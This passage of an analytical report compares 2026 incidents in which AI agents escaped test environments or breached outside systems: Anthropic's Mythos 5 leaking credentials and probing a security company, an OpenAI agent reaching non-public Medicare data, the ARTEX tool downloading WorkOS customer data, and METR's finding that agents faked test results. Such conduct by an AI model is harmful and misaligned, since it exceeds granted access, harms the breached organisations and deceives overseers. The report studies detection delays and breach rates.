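The research model's search complicates the contrast between criminals who choose among many victims and an agent with one assigned target. After losing its target, the model began to behave like a mass attacker. Scanning took almost no effort, so it needed to find only one weak system among thousands, as Herley's calculation implies for attempts that take very little effort.

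The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic did not begin looking until 23 July. It found all three the next day, contacted the victims on 27 July and made the incidents public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything.

The quickest intervention came at the public registry where Mythos 5 had placed its package, when automated security systems removed it after about an hour. By then one of the 15 systems had exposed a security company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into that company's infrastructure. Replacing the credentials would not undo the exposure of whatever the model read.

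Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational mistakes than to a failure of the models' training, and suggests that newer models may respond better. It has an interest in both conclusions, and it acknowledges that three unplanned incidents cannot replace a controlled comparison. The incidents are weak evidence of how readily Claude would break into systems unprompted, because it was told to attack and had reason to think the targets were fictional, but they are much better evidence that victims can fail to notice a break-in.

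Willing (2026), in *The Next CX Security Risk May Be the AI Agent*, reports that Anthropic disclosed another incident in September.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was looking for answers during an evaluation of an unreleased model. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

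OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Documents released in November show that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August and that officials saw the email on 11 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

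Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email. There is no sign that the portal's defenders acted to end the access, so detection gave no protection in this case.

The harm appears to have been limited. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records. But the government did not know about the incident for 12 weeks, so it could not have limited any harm during that time. If the agent had taken patient records, no later repair would have made them private again.

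OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, including Medicare. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four further incidents at government and university websites. The attempted breach in the headline began with simple requests to retrieve data, so an agent can start looking for a way into a site even outside a cybersecurity test.

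### WorkOS

Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that in the autumn an AI security tool called ARTEX left the environment where an independent researcher was testing it and entered the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company. How ARTEX got out is not yet public.

Several ordinary mistakes at WorkOS combined to let the tool in, and the company did not adequately limit how many requests the tool could make. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, but by then the tool had finished downloading customers' contact details and parts of their correspondence.

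The researcher came forward and said he had deleted the data without sharing it. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible. Customers still have to trust that no copy remains. A criminal with the same tool would have had no reason to come forward, and WorkOS might not have learned who had the data.

### The cases compared

| Case | Was one gap enough? | Effort | Time until someone noticed | What stopped it | Could anyone undo the harm? |
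|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, but each company's defences had a usable flaw | 17,600 recorded actions, most of which failed | About 2 days for the victim, 9 for OpenAI | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, then the victim cut off access | Systems yes, copied data no |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes for leaving the test, but the victims had weaknesses too | Six runs, one of which scanned about 9,000 targets | Three to four months for the earliest | A registry removed one package, and one model stopped itself | Credentials yes, copied data no |
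| Medicare | Unclear | Low, by OpenAI's account | Up to 55 days for OpenAI, 12 weeks for the government | No known intervention | No, but the data were only statistics |
| WorkOS | No, several mistakes combined | Five days at most | 5 days | The download had finished | Only if the researcher deleted every copy |

The incidents support weakest-link reasoning in one respect. A single overlooked mistake defeated the containment in Anthropic's tests, even though specialists ran the environment and it had been in use for months. At Hugging Face and WorkOS, the agents needed several flaws in a row and found them. The extra work did not stop these agents, though critics are right that barriers multiply an attacker's work.

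The cases also weaken the claim that detection usually makes up for flaws. Only Hugging Face noticed an intrusion while it was under way. OpenAI and Anthropic had extensive records of their agents' actions but took between nine days and several months to discover what the agents had done.

These delays may not be typical. Cases that nobody has noticed yet are missing from the table and would make the average delay longer. Attempts that defenders blocked within minutes would make it shorter, but they are also missing because they rarely make the news. Nobody knows which group is larger.

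### Why the cases give no rate

Anthropic comes closest to providing a rate because it counted the runs it searched. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's tests with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, almost 2,000 times that rate.

The two figures measure different things. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have obtained it. Most of those models may never have discovered a connection. To estimate how often agents misuse an opening, investigators would need to know how many agents had one, including those that ignored it and those that looked for it without success.

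The number of harmful runs is just as uncertain. Information Age reported in October that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches. Many of those may turn out to be harmless or duplicates, but the gap between these figures shows that the famous cases reveal little about the total.

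The records may also be incomplete. METR used AI models, which it warned were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, though only in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different records, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful tampering.

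Several of the best-documented cases also come from tests that told agents to attack something. The usual safeguards were off, and OpenAI's tests used impossible tasks. Such tests would probably overstate the rate for an agent improving a company's shipping software. That rate would still not be zero, since the Medicare agent was only looking for answers, and one of OpenAI's first warning signs in May came from an agent trying to fill in a spreadsheet.

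OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review agent tests going back to November 2025. If it publishes how many runs it searched, how many gave agents an opportunity for a breach, and how many breaches it found, outsiders could estimate a breach rate for at least one company's agents.
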